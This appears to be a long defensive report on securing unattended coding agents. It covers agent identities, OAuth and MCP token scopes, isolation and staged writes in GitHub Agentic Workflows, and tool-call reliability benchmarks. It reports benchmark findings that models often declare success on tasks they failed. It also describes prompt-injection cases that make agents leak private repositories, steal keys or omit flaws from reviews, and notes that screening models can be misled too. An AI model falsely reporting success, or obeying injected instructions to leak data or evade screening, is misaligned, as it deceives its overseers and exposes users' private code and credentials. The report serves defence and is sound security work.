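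GitHub knew in advance that Noma would publish. It did not respond to questions from The Register, and according to The Next Web, it had not added a note that Noma proposed about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks later wrote in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub had updated its documentation but that Noma considered the design flaw unresolved. Kiteworks is a security vendor, and its newsletter is weak evidence for either claim. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub made the product generally available on 28 October, including on its free plan. More teams will now have to make the choice that exposed Noma's test repository.

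In *‘GitLost’ Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi explains that the agent's permissions covered the whole organisation, while its input came from a public page. Teams can check for the same mismatch in other services by comparing who can write input for the agent with who is allowed to read the data it can access.

### Whose account the agent uses

The agent's permissions depend partly on whose identity it uses. It can act through an employee's linked accounts, a service account that several automations share, or its own identity.

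| | Employee's linked accounts | Shared service account | Separate agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Up to everything the employee can access | Everything that any of the automations needs | Only what this agent needs, if the team sets it up carefully |
| **Employee leaves** | The task may stop, or continue on a forgotten login | The automations continue | The agent continues, possibly with nobody responsible for it |
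| **Revocation** | May interrupt the employee's own work | Stops every automation that uses the account | Stops one agent |
| **Blame** | Falls on the employee | Unclear, because several automations use one name | Points to the agent, but not to whoever wrote its prompt |

Anthropic's scheduled tasks run as the employee who created them, even when that person is away, and are not shared with teammates. The person who sets up a nightly agent is often a senior developer with access to nearly everything, so the agent can inherit far more access than it needs to fix a bug.

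A shared service account keeps working through staff changes, but it accumulates permissions. If one automation needs Slack, another needs Linear and a third needs the private repositories, the account ends up with access to all three. Every automation that uses the account then has that combined access, even though none of them needs it.

Cursor now creates a dedicated account for each automation that a team administrator sets to run as a service account. Some older automations still share one service account, but each gets its own the next time someone saves it. The administrator also has to set up again any connections that relied on an employee's login, which is a good opportunity to grant less access. Archiving a dedicated account stops only its own automation.

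The name on a message or pull request does not always show whose authority the agent used. A Cursor automation that runs as its creator opens pull requests under the creator's GitHub account, but its comments appear under `cursor` and its Slack messages come from the Cursor bot. Automations with separate service accounts all open pull requests as `cursor`, so someone looking at GitHub can't tell which automation opened which pull request. The team needs logs that connect each action to a run and a person.

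The right to edit an agent's prompt should be at least as restricted as the agent's own access. Cursor lets a team allow all members to edit an automation, including one that runs as a service account. A member who can't open a private repository could then change the prompt so that the automation reads the repository for them, which would make the automation a confused deputy without any prompt injection.

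A separate identity is usually the best choice for the 2 a.m. run because the team can limit and revoke it without affecting anyone's work. On GitHub, the practical choice is a GitHub App, an identity that an organisation installs on chosen repositories. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends Apps over personal tokens because Apps allow finer permissions and replace their tokens automatically.

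Running the agent under an employee's account has one advantage, which is that the employee can't approve the agent's pull requests, because GitHub does not let people approve their own. If the agent has its own identity, the employee who wrote its prompt may be able to approve the result without a second person looking at it. A team that uses separate identities should require approval from someone other than the agent's owner. It also needs to name that owner, and a successor when the owner leaves.

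A separate identity does not by itself reduce the number of leak paths. If the team gives that identity access to every source, store and channel in the example, it has the same 18 paths.

### What an OAuth permission covers

Most connectors get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on an account without knowing its password. When an employee links Slack to an agent, Slack shows which permissions the agent's vendor wants. If the employee agrees, the vendor receives an access token and sends it with each request to Slack.

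The permissions are called scopes. For example, Slack's `chat:write` scope allows an app to post messages, and `channels:history` allows it to read messages in public channels. A team that needs only the morning summary can grant `chat:write` without `channels:history`, if the connector offers that choice. Other scopes are much broader, such as GitHub's older `repo` scope, which covers reading and writing in every repository the user can access, public or private. Scopes also describe kinds of action, not their purpose, so no scope can allow an agent to read customer notes but forbid it to repeat them in public.

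Access tokens often expire within hours. An employee can't log in again before every nightly run, so many services also issue a refresh token, which the vendor can use to get new access tokens without another login. A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token because it can keep working for months, until it expires or someone revokes it. Some services replace the refresh token each time it is used. If a thief and the vendor then both use the same one, the service can detect the reuse and cancel the access.

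#### The rules for MCP

Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is optional and based on OAuth, but a remote server that supports it should follow a common set of rules. Under the specification's June and November 2025 revisions, the agent's software must state which MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for another service. The server also must not forward the agent's token to the service behind it, and needs a separate token for that service. These rules prevent a malicious or careless server from reusing a token elsewhere.

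The November revision also describes how an agent can start with few scopes and request more when an operation needs them. This works well when a developer is present to approve the request. In an unattended run, nobody can approve the additional scope, so the team must either grant it in advance or accept that the operation will fail. MCP servers that run on the agent's machine follow different rules and usually take their credentials from the environment.

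The specification also uses the term "confused deputy", but for a narrower problem, in which an attacker exploits a user's earlier consent to get access through an MCP server that connects many clients to one service. Its remedy, asking for consent separately for each client, does not help with GitLost or the 18 paths. If the 2 a.m. agent reads a customer note through Linear's server and posts it through GitHub's, both servers receive valid tokens with suitable scopes. The data moves between them in the agent's conversation, which neither server can inspect.

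### When someone steals the connector's tokens

An attacker can also bypass the agent and steal the tokens from the vendor that stores them. In August 2025, attackers did this to the software company Salesloft, which owns Drift, a chat agent for sales websites. Drift's customers had linked it to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. The attackers had broken into Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens. Between 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to export data from Salesforce and searched it for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords.

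Google estimated that the thefts affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were among them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. Customers' passwords and login checks had offered no protection, because the tokens gave access that the customers had already approved.

The case shows the risk of storing many customers' connector tokens in one place, which vendors of hosted agents also do. It did not involve prompt injection, so it provides no evidence about how well agents resist such attacks. Careful prompts and a strong model would not have helped a Drift customer. Narrower token scopes would have reduced what the attackers could export, and customers could have limited the later damage by keeping passwords out of support records.

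Two cases from 2026 involve related weaknesses on a smaller scale, though neither is a theft from a connector vendor. SC Media's *Private GitLab email addresses exposed in public documentation* describes a feature that lets people create work items in a GitLab project by email. The private address contains a long-lived token, and anyone who knows the address can act as the token's owner. Researchers at the security company Aikido found such addresses in public READMEs and support pages. By changing the end of the address, an attacker could create merge requests (GitLab's version of pull requests) and potentially access code or secrets, within the owner's permissions. Email also bypasses the project's IP address restrictions. GitLab has since explained the risk in its interface and documentation. Aikido did not report any attacks that used the exposed addresses.

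In the other case, attackers did use the credentials. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign that uses stolen GitHub tokens to extract secrets from private repositories. GitHub can hold a malicious workflow until someone approves it, but not in private repositories. A company whose nightly agent uses a personal access token should therefore assume that theft of the token could expose the secrets in every private repository it can write to.

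If the agent's tokens are stolen, the company has to revoke them at each service, because closing the agent's account with its vendor may leave them valid. For the 2 a.m. run, those services are GitHub, Linear, Slack and the monitoring service. The company can revoke the tokens faster if it already has a list of each connection, its scopes, the account behind it and the person who can revoke it.

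## Isolating the agent and checking its writes

A team can limit the damage from a misled agent without making the model harder to mislead. It can keep credentials where the agent's programs can't reach them and hold back the agent's changes until other software has checked them. GitHub Agentic Workflows does both. GitHub designed it assuming that the agent will try to read data it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

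### From the prompt to a running agent

The compiler that produces the Actions workflow also checks the author's settings. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it rejects invalid settings and expressions that refer to secrets. It also pins each reusable action to a specific commit, so that later changes to the code behind a version name don't affect the workflow. In strict mode, it refuses write permissions for the agent's job and wildcards in the network rules. These checks catch configuration mistakes before a run starts, but they don't control how the agent uses its permissions during the run.

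When an event arrives, the workflow checks the role of the person who caused it and then cleans the text. It disables mentions so that nobody gets a stray notification, converts HTML tags to harmless text, removes links to unlisted domains and cuts off anything beyond 0.5 MB. An instruction in plain English would pass through all of this. The cut-off also does not prevent the attack that runs up model costs, because the longest pull request description that GitHub allows (65,536 characters) is under the limit.

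The agent then runs in its own container. It needs the compilers and other programs already installed on the runner, so the container gives it a read-only view of the runner's files and hides selected folders behind empty ones. GitHub describes this as a trade-off, because installing everything inside the container would duplicate setup work and require access to more websites. The model key and connector credentials are in other containers, which should block the attack on Gemini CLI in which a command read the model key from its parent process.

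The agent's container can reach the network only through a firewall, which checks each destination against the egress allowlist. The setup program drops its permission to change the network rules before it launches the agent, so a misled agent can't remove the restriction. The firewall blocks a direct upload to an attacker's server, but not a leak through a permitted site, such as the one Meged of Novee achieved with public download counts. That leak arguably used a covert channel, which GitHub excludes from its threat model.

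Requests to the model go through the **API proxy**, which holds the model key. The agent never receives this key, so a prompt injection can't make the agent publish it, as happened with agents' keys in the Comment and Control attacks. But GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. An attacker who runs code there could still use the model at the team's expense until the run ends.

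The **MCP gateway** protects the connectors in a similar way. It starts each MCP server in a separate container and keeps the servers' credentials away from the agent. The team lists the tools the agent may call on each server, and the system blocks the rest. If the list for GitHub contains only tools for reading issues and searching code, the agent can't delete a repository through that server, even if the token would allow it. It can still search all the code the token gives access to.

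All of these barriers depend on the firewall, the gateway, the container software and the runner's operating system. A serious flaw in one of them could expose what the others protect.

### How a staged write reaches GitHub

The agent runs in a job with read-only access to GitHub. To open an issue, the agent calls a tool named `create_issue` with a title and text. A small server beside the agent checks the format, adds the request to a file and reports success without contacting GitHub. After the agent finishes, the workflow passes the file to a separate job that has permission to create issues. The agent therefore receives the success report before the issue exists, and anything it then writes about the new issue may turn out to be wrong.

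GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out what happens next. The write job goes through these checks in order, and a request has to pass all of them before the job calls GitHub's API:

1. Does the request have the required fields?
2. Has the agent stayed within the limit for this type of write? If the limit is three issues and the agent proposes four, the job rejects all four.
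3. Does the text contain unsafe content that the job has to remove?
4. Do the links lead to permitted domains? This check applies only if the team has listed some.
5. Is the target repository allowed? Without an explicit list, the agent can write only to the workflow's own repository.
6. Do references to other items, such as a parent issue, lead to something that exists?

These checks limit spam, malformed requests and writes to the wrong repository. They are slightly weaker by default, because the compiler lets the agent open one issue if the workflow's author doesn't configure any staged writes. One issue is enough to publish private data on a public repository, so an author who wants a read-only agent should inspect the compiled workflow.

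Before the write job starts, another job screens the proposed changes. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this job gives a model the agent's output, its code changes and the original prompt, and has the model check for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. The workflow applies none of the writes if the model reports any of these or if the screening job fails, for example because a large code change takes too long to analyse.

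The specification also covers notes that agents keep between runs, which pose the same risk as the memories of Cursor's automations. Each run has a trust level based on the content it accepts, and it saves its notes in a Git branch for that level. Runs at a lower level can read notes from a higher one, but not the reverse.

All of this is GitHub's own account of its product. The specification is a working draft and has no standard test suite yet for checking whether an implementation follows it. GitInject's attacks did not cover Agentic Workflows, so there is no comparable measurement of how often the whole design stops an attack.

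### Network and secret controls in hosted environments

Vendors that run the agent on their own machines offer some of the same protections. The following comparison of vendor-hosted machines draws on Anthropic's *cloud environments* and Cursor's *Secrets & Network*.

| | Anthropic | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| **Default network access** | Package registries and other listed domains | Any website |
| **Still reachable under an allowlist** | GitHub, connectors and hosts for which the team has stored a network secret | Cursor's own services and code hosts |
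| **Ordinary environment variables** | Any command the agent runs can read them | The agent can read them |
| **Protected secrets** | A proxy adds the secret after the request has left the machine | The secret is on the machine, but Cursor masks it in tool results, transcripts and commits |
| **Team-wide network policy** | Owners can offer a shared environment, but can't impose its allowlist on members' own environments | Enterprise administrators can lock one policy for everyone |

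Anthropic's network secrets let the agent call the service without ever having the key. But Cursor's runtime secrets are still environment variables, so a program on the machine can presumably read one and send it to a website without displaying it. Masking mainly prevents accidental disclosure in a log or a commit.

Cursor's agents also run every terminal command without asking, and Cursor warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to make them upload code to a malicious site. A team that uses Cursor for the nightly run should therefore start by replacing the open network default with an allowlist of specific addresses. For example, the agents upload screenshots and videos to one Amazon storage address, and Cursor advises against allowing all storage addresses in that region because an attacker can create one there too.

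Storing a network secret for a host also lets the agent reach that host, even if Anthropic's allowlist would otherwise block it. Every session in the environment can use the secret, whoever started the session. A team can keep the nightly run's secrets away from other work by giving the run a separate environment.

Anthropic also places a proxy between the agent and GitHub. The agent's machine has only a limited credential, which the proxy exchanges for the real one. API requests work only for repositories attached to the session, so attaching fewer repositories limits what a misled agent can read. The proxy rejects branch deletions and tag pushes, which would block attempts to move a release tag to unreviewed code, but the proxy does not limit which branches the agent can update.

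### Credentials that expire

Some jobs need access to a cloud account, and a permanent key stored for that purpose remains useful to a thief until someone revokes it. Workload identity federation replaces the permanent key with a short-lived one. The exchange works as follows:

1. The job asks the platform it runs on for an identity token. This is a signed statement that typically names the repository, the branch and the workflow.
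2. The job sends the identity token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider verifies the signature and compares the details with a rule that the team has written.
4. If they match, the provider returns an access token for one role, often valid for about an hour.

On Cursor's machines, the agent can get such an identity token from a local socket and present it to AWS, Google Cloud, Azure or any other service that accepts OpenID Connect (OIDC). Cursor recommends this over storing long-lived keys. Cline made a similar change when it replaced its permanent npm token after the unauthorised release.

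Expiry limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token, but an hour is long enough to do serious damage. Suppose the 2 a.m. run gets a one-hour token to read error reports from cloud storage, and an attacker steals it after five minutes. The attacker has 55 minutes to copy the reports and can keep the copies after the token expires. If the token also allowed deletion, the data could be deleted in seconds, as in the PocketOS case. If it allowed the creation of new credentials, the attacker could create a permanent one and keep access after the original token expired.

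An attacker who controls the agent may also be able to request new tokens. If the run lasts 40 minutes and the attacker gets a new one-hour token just before it ends, the access lasts until about minute 100. After that, the attacker has to mislead the agent again in another run. This is still much shorter than in the Drift thefts, in which the attackers exported customer data for ten days.

The identity check does not stop prompt injection. A misled agent still runs in the genuine job, so it passes the check. The rule needs to be narrow, because if it accepts any workflow in the repository, an agent that sorts public issues could get the role meant for releases. It is safer to let only the job that applies staged writes request a token, because the agent has finished by then. Connectors for services such as Linear and Slack generally rely on stored OAuth tokens, which federation does not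 replace.

### Countermeasures tested on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested several measures that a team can add to an ordinary workflow with less effort. They used nine of their attacks, all of which arrive in pull requests. Four steal credentials, four manipulate a review and one runs up costs. They also used five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing missing tests, and ran each attack and task five times with each defence.

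| Defence | Credential thefts that succeed | Manipulated reviews that succeed | Cost attacks that succeed | All attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Checkout token not stored | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricted tools | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Markdown files removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| These three measures together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
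| Author filter alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Three measures and author filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| No permission to merge | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The first measure is a one-line setting, `persist-credentials: false`, which stops the checkout action from leaving the repository token on the disk. It had no downside in the tests, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the action, with or without an agent. If later steps in a workflow rely on the stored token, the workflow would have to pass it to them directly. The setting does not protect the Gemini API key, which the remaining attack steals from another process.

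Restricting the agent's tools also stopped that theft, but it blocked a legitimate task that needed a shell. Deleting Markdown files from the copied code removes malicious instruction files, along with genuine documentation and the project's own instructions for the agent. With all three measures in place, the only two attacks that worked were a misleading pull request description and a very long one.

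The author filter runs the agent only for contributors on a trusted list. It stopped all nine attacks because they all came from people outside that list. But outside contributors no longer get an automated review, and reviewing their work may be the main reason an open-source project wanted the agent. The filter also doesn't protect against a malicious instruction file that someone has already merged.

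On these figures, the filter alone looks better than all four measures together, since the agent completed four legitimate tasks instead of three. But the tests included no attacks through a trusted person's pull request, which might contain a file copied from elsewhere. The other three measures could still help against such attacks. The suite is also small, so a single task changes the completion rate by 20 percentage points.

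#### Why manipulated reviews are hard to prevent

In one of these attacks, Claude didn't flag an insecure comparison of security tokens after an instruction file claimed that another team reviewed such code. Restricting credentials and tools doesn't prevent this, because the agent can leave something out of a review without a shell, a secret or an extra permission, and its only write is the comment the team wants it to post. Removing the Markdown files works when the instruction is in one of them, but not when it is in the pull request's description.

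Removing the agent's permission to merge did not change the attack count, because the agent still posted the misleading review. Removing it does prevent the agent from merging the flawed code, so a maintainer can still find the flaw, but the maintainer has to read the code without relying on the agent's approval.

#### GitHub's new defaults

GitHub now blocks some of the same routes by default. In June, GitHub (2026) changed the checkout action so that a workflow started by `pull_request_target` can't use it to copy code from a fork's pull request unless the workflow's author allows it. The change doesn't cover code fetched with other commands, or workflows started by other events, such as a comment.

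GitHub is due to start blocking the `pull_request_target` trigger on 2 December 2026 in public repositories that have relied on its default policy, according to its *Securely using pull_request_target*. Until then, the policy only records which runs it would have blocked. GitInject's theft of the Gemini key required this trigger, so a repository that keeps the default should no longer be exposed to it after that date. The attacks on the Claude and Codex workflows used the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, which the policy does not restrict.

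Organisations can also apply something like an author filter to all their workflows. GitHub (2026) lets them set rules for which people, apps and events may start a workflow, so someone can have permission to contribute code without being able to start an agent.

### Whether an agent without secrets or direct writes is safe

An agent that has no secrets and can't write anything directly can still do harm through what it passes to the next stage. GitHub's stated aim is only to confine a compromised component to the stage in which it runs and to whatever it passes on.

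An allowed write can contain private data, as GitLost showed with a public comment. A scanner can recognise the pattern of an access token, but a paragraph from a private README looks like any other text. GitHub leaves it to the team to restrict what the agent can read. GitHub has also announced controls based on whether data comes from a public or a private repository. These would address the cause more directly, provided they also cover data from services such as Linear. Until a team has them, restricting what the agent can read works well if it only sorts public issues, but poorly if it needs private code to fix a bug.

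An action can also pass every check and still be wrong. If a ticket asks the agent to remove a price table that a customer still uses, the resulting pull request has the right format, stays within the limit and goes to the right repository. The GitHub specification acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. It also offers a preview mode that shows the proposed writes without carrying them out. This is useful for testing a new workflow, but the agent can't open pull requests while the mode is on. The designers reject manual approval of every action as a bottleneck, so they accept that some automated actions will be wrong. This is reasonable for a draft pull request, which a developer can close, but less reasonable for a message to customers.

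The third objection is that an argument that misled the agent might also mislead the model that screens its output. The screener reads text that an outsider may have influenced, and by default it is the same kind of model as the agent. Manipulated reviews show that a model can overlook a flaw when the text gives it a plausible reason to.

GitHub's design limits the consequences of such a mistake. The screening job has no write permission and can only approve or block, and the checks on format, number and destination still apply if it approves something it shouldn't. GitHub also lets teams use a different model for screening, or run conventional scanners alongside the model or in place of it. A different model is less likely to make the same mistake, and persuasive text doesn't affect a secret scanner. Neither would reliably catch a review that omits a flaw. Teams can also switch screening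 off, which they might do if false alarms are frequent.

The design therefore protects convincingly against stolen credentials and writes the team never allowed, but the team still depends on a model or a person to judge the content of allowed writes.

### Applying the measures to the 2 a.m. run

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the company could give the 2 a.m. agent tools to read Linear tickets, error reports and code, and keep the credentials for all three in the gateway. It would stage the writes as follows:

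| Write | Support for staging | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Draft pull request | Built in | A limit of one per run, a list of allowed repositories and a way to start the tests |
| Linear status and comment | Through a custom job | Code that calls Linear and checks the ticket number and the new status |
| Slack summary | Through a custom job | A secret web address for posting to one channel, and checks on the message |

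The pull request is the easiest to stage, but GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* notes that pull requests created this way don't start CI by default. Unless the company configures a trigger, the developer who reviews the fix in the morning would see only the agent's own account of its tests.

Linear and Slack need more work. GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* shows how a separate job can hold the secret for an outside service and act on the agent's request after the agent has finished. The Slack sample prevents the message from breaking the request's format but otherwise posts whatever the agent wrote, so the company would have to add any limits on length, links or mentions. For Linear, the job should take the ticket number from a record that the agent can't change and accept only certain statuses, such as "in review". Otherwise, a misled agent could close someone else's ticket. The company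 would also have to write the preview for each custom job.

GitHub also supports short scripts for simple outputs, but these have no direct access to secrets. Its sample script for posting to Slack only writes a line to the log and returns success. If a company copied it unchanged, the nightly run would succeed without posting anything to Slack.

The order of the writes also matters. The agent composes the Slack summary before the pull request exists, so the message could announce a fix that the checks later reject. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a built-in write can depend on another and runs only if that one succeeds. This doesn't apply to custom jobs such as the Slack job. The company can make the Slack job wait for the built-in writes to finish, and should have it confirm that the pull request exists before posting.

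These measures also cut the broadly connected agent's leak paths from 18 to 6. A Slack job that can only post removes the agent's access to Slack history, and a tight egress allowlist blocks most web requests. That leaves three sources of outside text, two private stores and one public channel (3 × 2 × 1 = 6), and all six paths end in text published on GitHub. For a bug in the public library, the company could have a person approve the pull request before it becomes visible, or run the agent without access to the private repositories and customer notes.

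Hosted products make it harder to check the agent's writes. When an agent uses an Anthropic connector to change a Linear ticket, the change takes effect during the run, with no separate job to check it. Connector traffic also bypasses the egress allowlist, so network settings can't block the change. The company could instead leave out the Slack connector and give the agent read-only access to Linear, if the connector offers that choice. The agent would put its proposed ticket update in the pull request's description, and a conventional workflow would check the update and apply it once a developer had merged the fix. The ticket would then change in the morning instead of overnight, which is early enough because the team is asleep at 2 a.m.

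## How often tool calls fail and how failures add up

Isolation and staged writes limit the damage from a misled agent. But the 2 a.m. run can also fail without an attacker and with every permission set correctly, because a tool call goes wrong. A call fails if the agent picks the wrong tool, supplies the wrong arguments, doesn't get the intended effect or misreads the result, even if the service reports no error.

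### Kinds of failure

| Failure | Example | Can the harness detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent comments on a ticket when it should change the status | No, because both calls are valid |
| Malformed arguments | The agent leaves out the ticket number | Yes |
| Plausible but wrong arguments | The agent updates ticket 482 instead of 428 | No |
| Expired authorisation | Linear rejects the token | Usually, from the error code |
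| Rate limit | The monitoring service refuses further requests for a minute | Usually, from the error code |
| Changed interface | A service renames the field for a ticket's status | Only if the old name causes an error |
| Truncated result | The agent gets 50 of 120 tickets and picks the top bug from those | Only if the response indicates that there are more |
| Failure reported as success | A script writes the Slack message to a log, sends nothing and returns success | No |

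The harness can detect a failed tool call only from the request and the response. It can check the arguments against the tool's schema (the formal description of what the tool accepts) and recognise error codes, but these codes are sometimes misleading. For example, GitHub may return "not found" when a token has no access to a private repository, so a permission problem looks like a missing repository.

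To detect the other failures, a conventional program has to check the state of the services after the run, for example that the ticket's status is "in review", that the draft pull request exists and that exactly one message reached the Slack channel. As with staged writes, the ticket number has to come from a record that the agent can't change. The program would still miss a misread result. If the agent mistakes an old stack trace for the current one and fixes the wrong fault, the accounts look normal.

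Silent failures appear to be more common. In *MCPMark*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models 127 tasks on five MCP servers, including GitHub and the document service Notion, and used a program to check the final state. For every model, most failures were runs that ended normally with a wrong result. These made up more than 80% of failures for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Malformed calls were a noticeable problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at around 10%.

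Models also tend to report such failures as successes. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), produced for the workflow automation company Zapier, tested models on office tasks across 47 simulated applications. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Often the model had processed only some of the items on a list but summarised the work as if it had finished. A Slack summary from the 2 a.m. agent is therefore poor evidence that the ticket and the pull request are in order.

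Scale AI reports that, on average across models, 36.0% of failed tasks in its MCP Atlas benchmark involved no tool call, 25.8% failed because the model stopped partway through, and 14.2% had wrong or missing arguments. This breakdown was published alongside a top score of 62.3%, well below the current top score, so it probably describes older models. Newer models may make fewer of the cruder errors, such as not using the tools.

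### Twelve calls a night

Suppose the 2 a.m. run makes 12 calls. The agent lists the tickets, opens one, fetches the error report, searches the code, opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, pushes a branch, opens the draft pull request, changes the ticket's status, adds a comment and posts to Slack. If each call succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 12 succeed is 0.99¹², or about 88.6%. Over 30 nights, the team can expect about 3.4 failed runs (30 × 0.114). The chance of 30 nights without a failed run is 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 2.7%.

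| Reliability of one call | Clean runs | Failed runs in 30 nights | Chance of a clean month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.6% | 3.4 | 2.7% |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 0.36 | 70% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

The 99% is an assumption, and the calculation counts a run as failed if any call fails. But the harness returns an error to the model, which can often correct the call or find another way, though repeating a write can be dangerous. The percentage is therefore best read as the share of calls that succeed or whose failures are corrected.

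Twelve calls per run may also be an underestimate. Models averaged 17.4 calls per task in *MCPMark*, and Opus 4.7 averaged 29.8 in *AutomationBench*. If a run makes 30 calls and each succeeds 99% of the time, only 74% of runs finish without a failed call, and a nightly job would have a failure on nearly eight nights a month.

#### When failures are not independent

An expired token breaks the assumption that calls fail independently. If the agent's Linear token expires on the 21st and nobody logs in again for ten nights, every call to Linear fails in all ten nightly runs.

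The average doesn't show whether failures are scattered or come from one long outage. Suppose all failures come from a ten-night outage that occurs in 34% of months. The average is again 3.4 failed runs a month, but 66% of months have no failures, compared with 2.7% if failures are independent. The team might have two good months, conclude that the run is reliable, and then have ten runs fail in the next.

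Scattered and clustered failures also need different responses. A call that fails because of a rate limit may work a minute later. A call with an expired token will fail every time the agent retries it, so the team needs an alert on the first night. Retries also fail after an interface change, and every automation that uses the service can break on the same day.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

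Researchers use **pass@k** for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and the similarly named **pass^k** for the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ. For *p* = 0.9, pass@8 is practically 100% and pass^8 is 43%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on simulated customer service tasks and introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent solves the same task in all k attempts. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

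pass@k suits a developer who can look at several attempts and keep the best one. In an unattended run, nobody is there to discard a bad attempt before it changes a ticket or sends a message, so the team needs to know pass^k. There is a partial exception for the code fix. The agent can try several patches in its own folder and keep one that passes the tests, so for that step pass@k matters too, provided the tests are good enough to recognise a correct fix.

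#### Why the average misleads

pass^k depends on how success rates vary across tasks as well as on their average. Suppose an agent succeeds every time at half of its tasks and 80% of the time at the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, and its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2 = 58%. Calculating from the average alone would give 0.9⁸ = 43%, which is correct only if the agent is equally reliable at every task.

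An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. A team would probably prefer this agent, because it could identify the kind of task that always fails and assign it to a person. With the other agent, half the tasks each fail one night in five, and running every task once wouldn't show which half.

In practice, agents fail more often on some tasks than on others. In *MCPMark*, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort succeeded in 52.6% of runs. It solved 33.9% of tasks in all four attempts and 68.5% at least once. If every task had been equally hard, those figures would have been 7.6% and 94.9%.

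An agent's total benchmark score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks change between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet 16 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others, while 15 always passed and one always failed. *AgentLens* deliberately used a mid-range model that would show variation, so a stronger model might be steadier. Shepard and Salimans report that *AutomationBench* scores typically vary by less than 1% between runs, but this doesn't show how many individual tasks changed from success to failure. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also treats changes in the total score and consistency on a single task as separate questions.

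An agent's results can vary between runs even with random word choice turned off. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set this randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and outcomes still varied. They suggest small rounding differences and changing server load as possible causes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also considers ambiguous instructions and changes of plan between runs. Teams have the most control over the instructions, and can, for example, define which bug counts as the "top" one.

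### Whether consistency has kept up with average success

Average success at tool use has risen quickly. On MCP Atlas, which covers 36 real MCP servers, Claude Opus 4.5 passes 69.8% of tasks, and the current leader, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, passes 88.1%. On *AutomationBench*, the best score was 9.9% in April 2026, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 26.0% by July, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Neither leaderboard reports pass^k.

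Toolathlon (*The Tool Decathlon*) does report it. Its 108 tasks span 32 applications and take about 20 turns on average, and each model gets three attempts at each task. The table combines leaderboard results up to March 2026 with Anthropic's own results from July on a revised version, Toolathlon-Verified. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Version | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Share of solved tasks that it solved every time |
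|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Original | 27.5% | 38.9% | 16.7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Original | 35.2% | 54.6% | 16.7% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Original | 37.7% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 48.8% | 62.0% | 34.3% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verified | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 84% |

DeepSeek and Qwen have similar averages, but these don't show how consistent each model is. Qwen succeeded in all three attempts on about 50% more tasks than DeepSeek.

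Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5, average success rose by 31.8 points and success in all three attempts rose by 38.8 points, so consistency seems to have improved more than average success. Part of the gain may come from the revision, because people reviewed the tasks and the checking programs, and a faulty checker can make a good agent look unreliable. Anthropic also used its own harness and tested its own models. Opus 5 still solved 15 of the 108 tasks in some attempts but not in others. These are the dangerous tasks for a nightly job, because a trial run may well succeed even though later runs can fail.

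Rabanser and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, finding only small improvements in reliability across 15 models released over 24 months. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks from *τ-bench*. Outcome consistency was low for all models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

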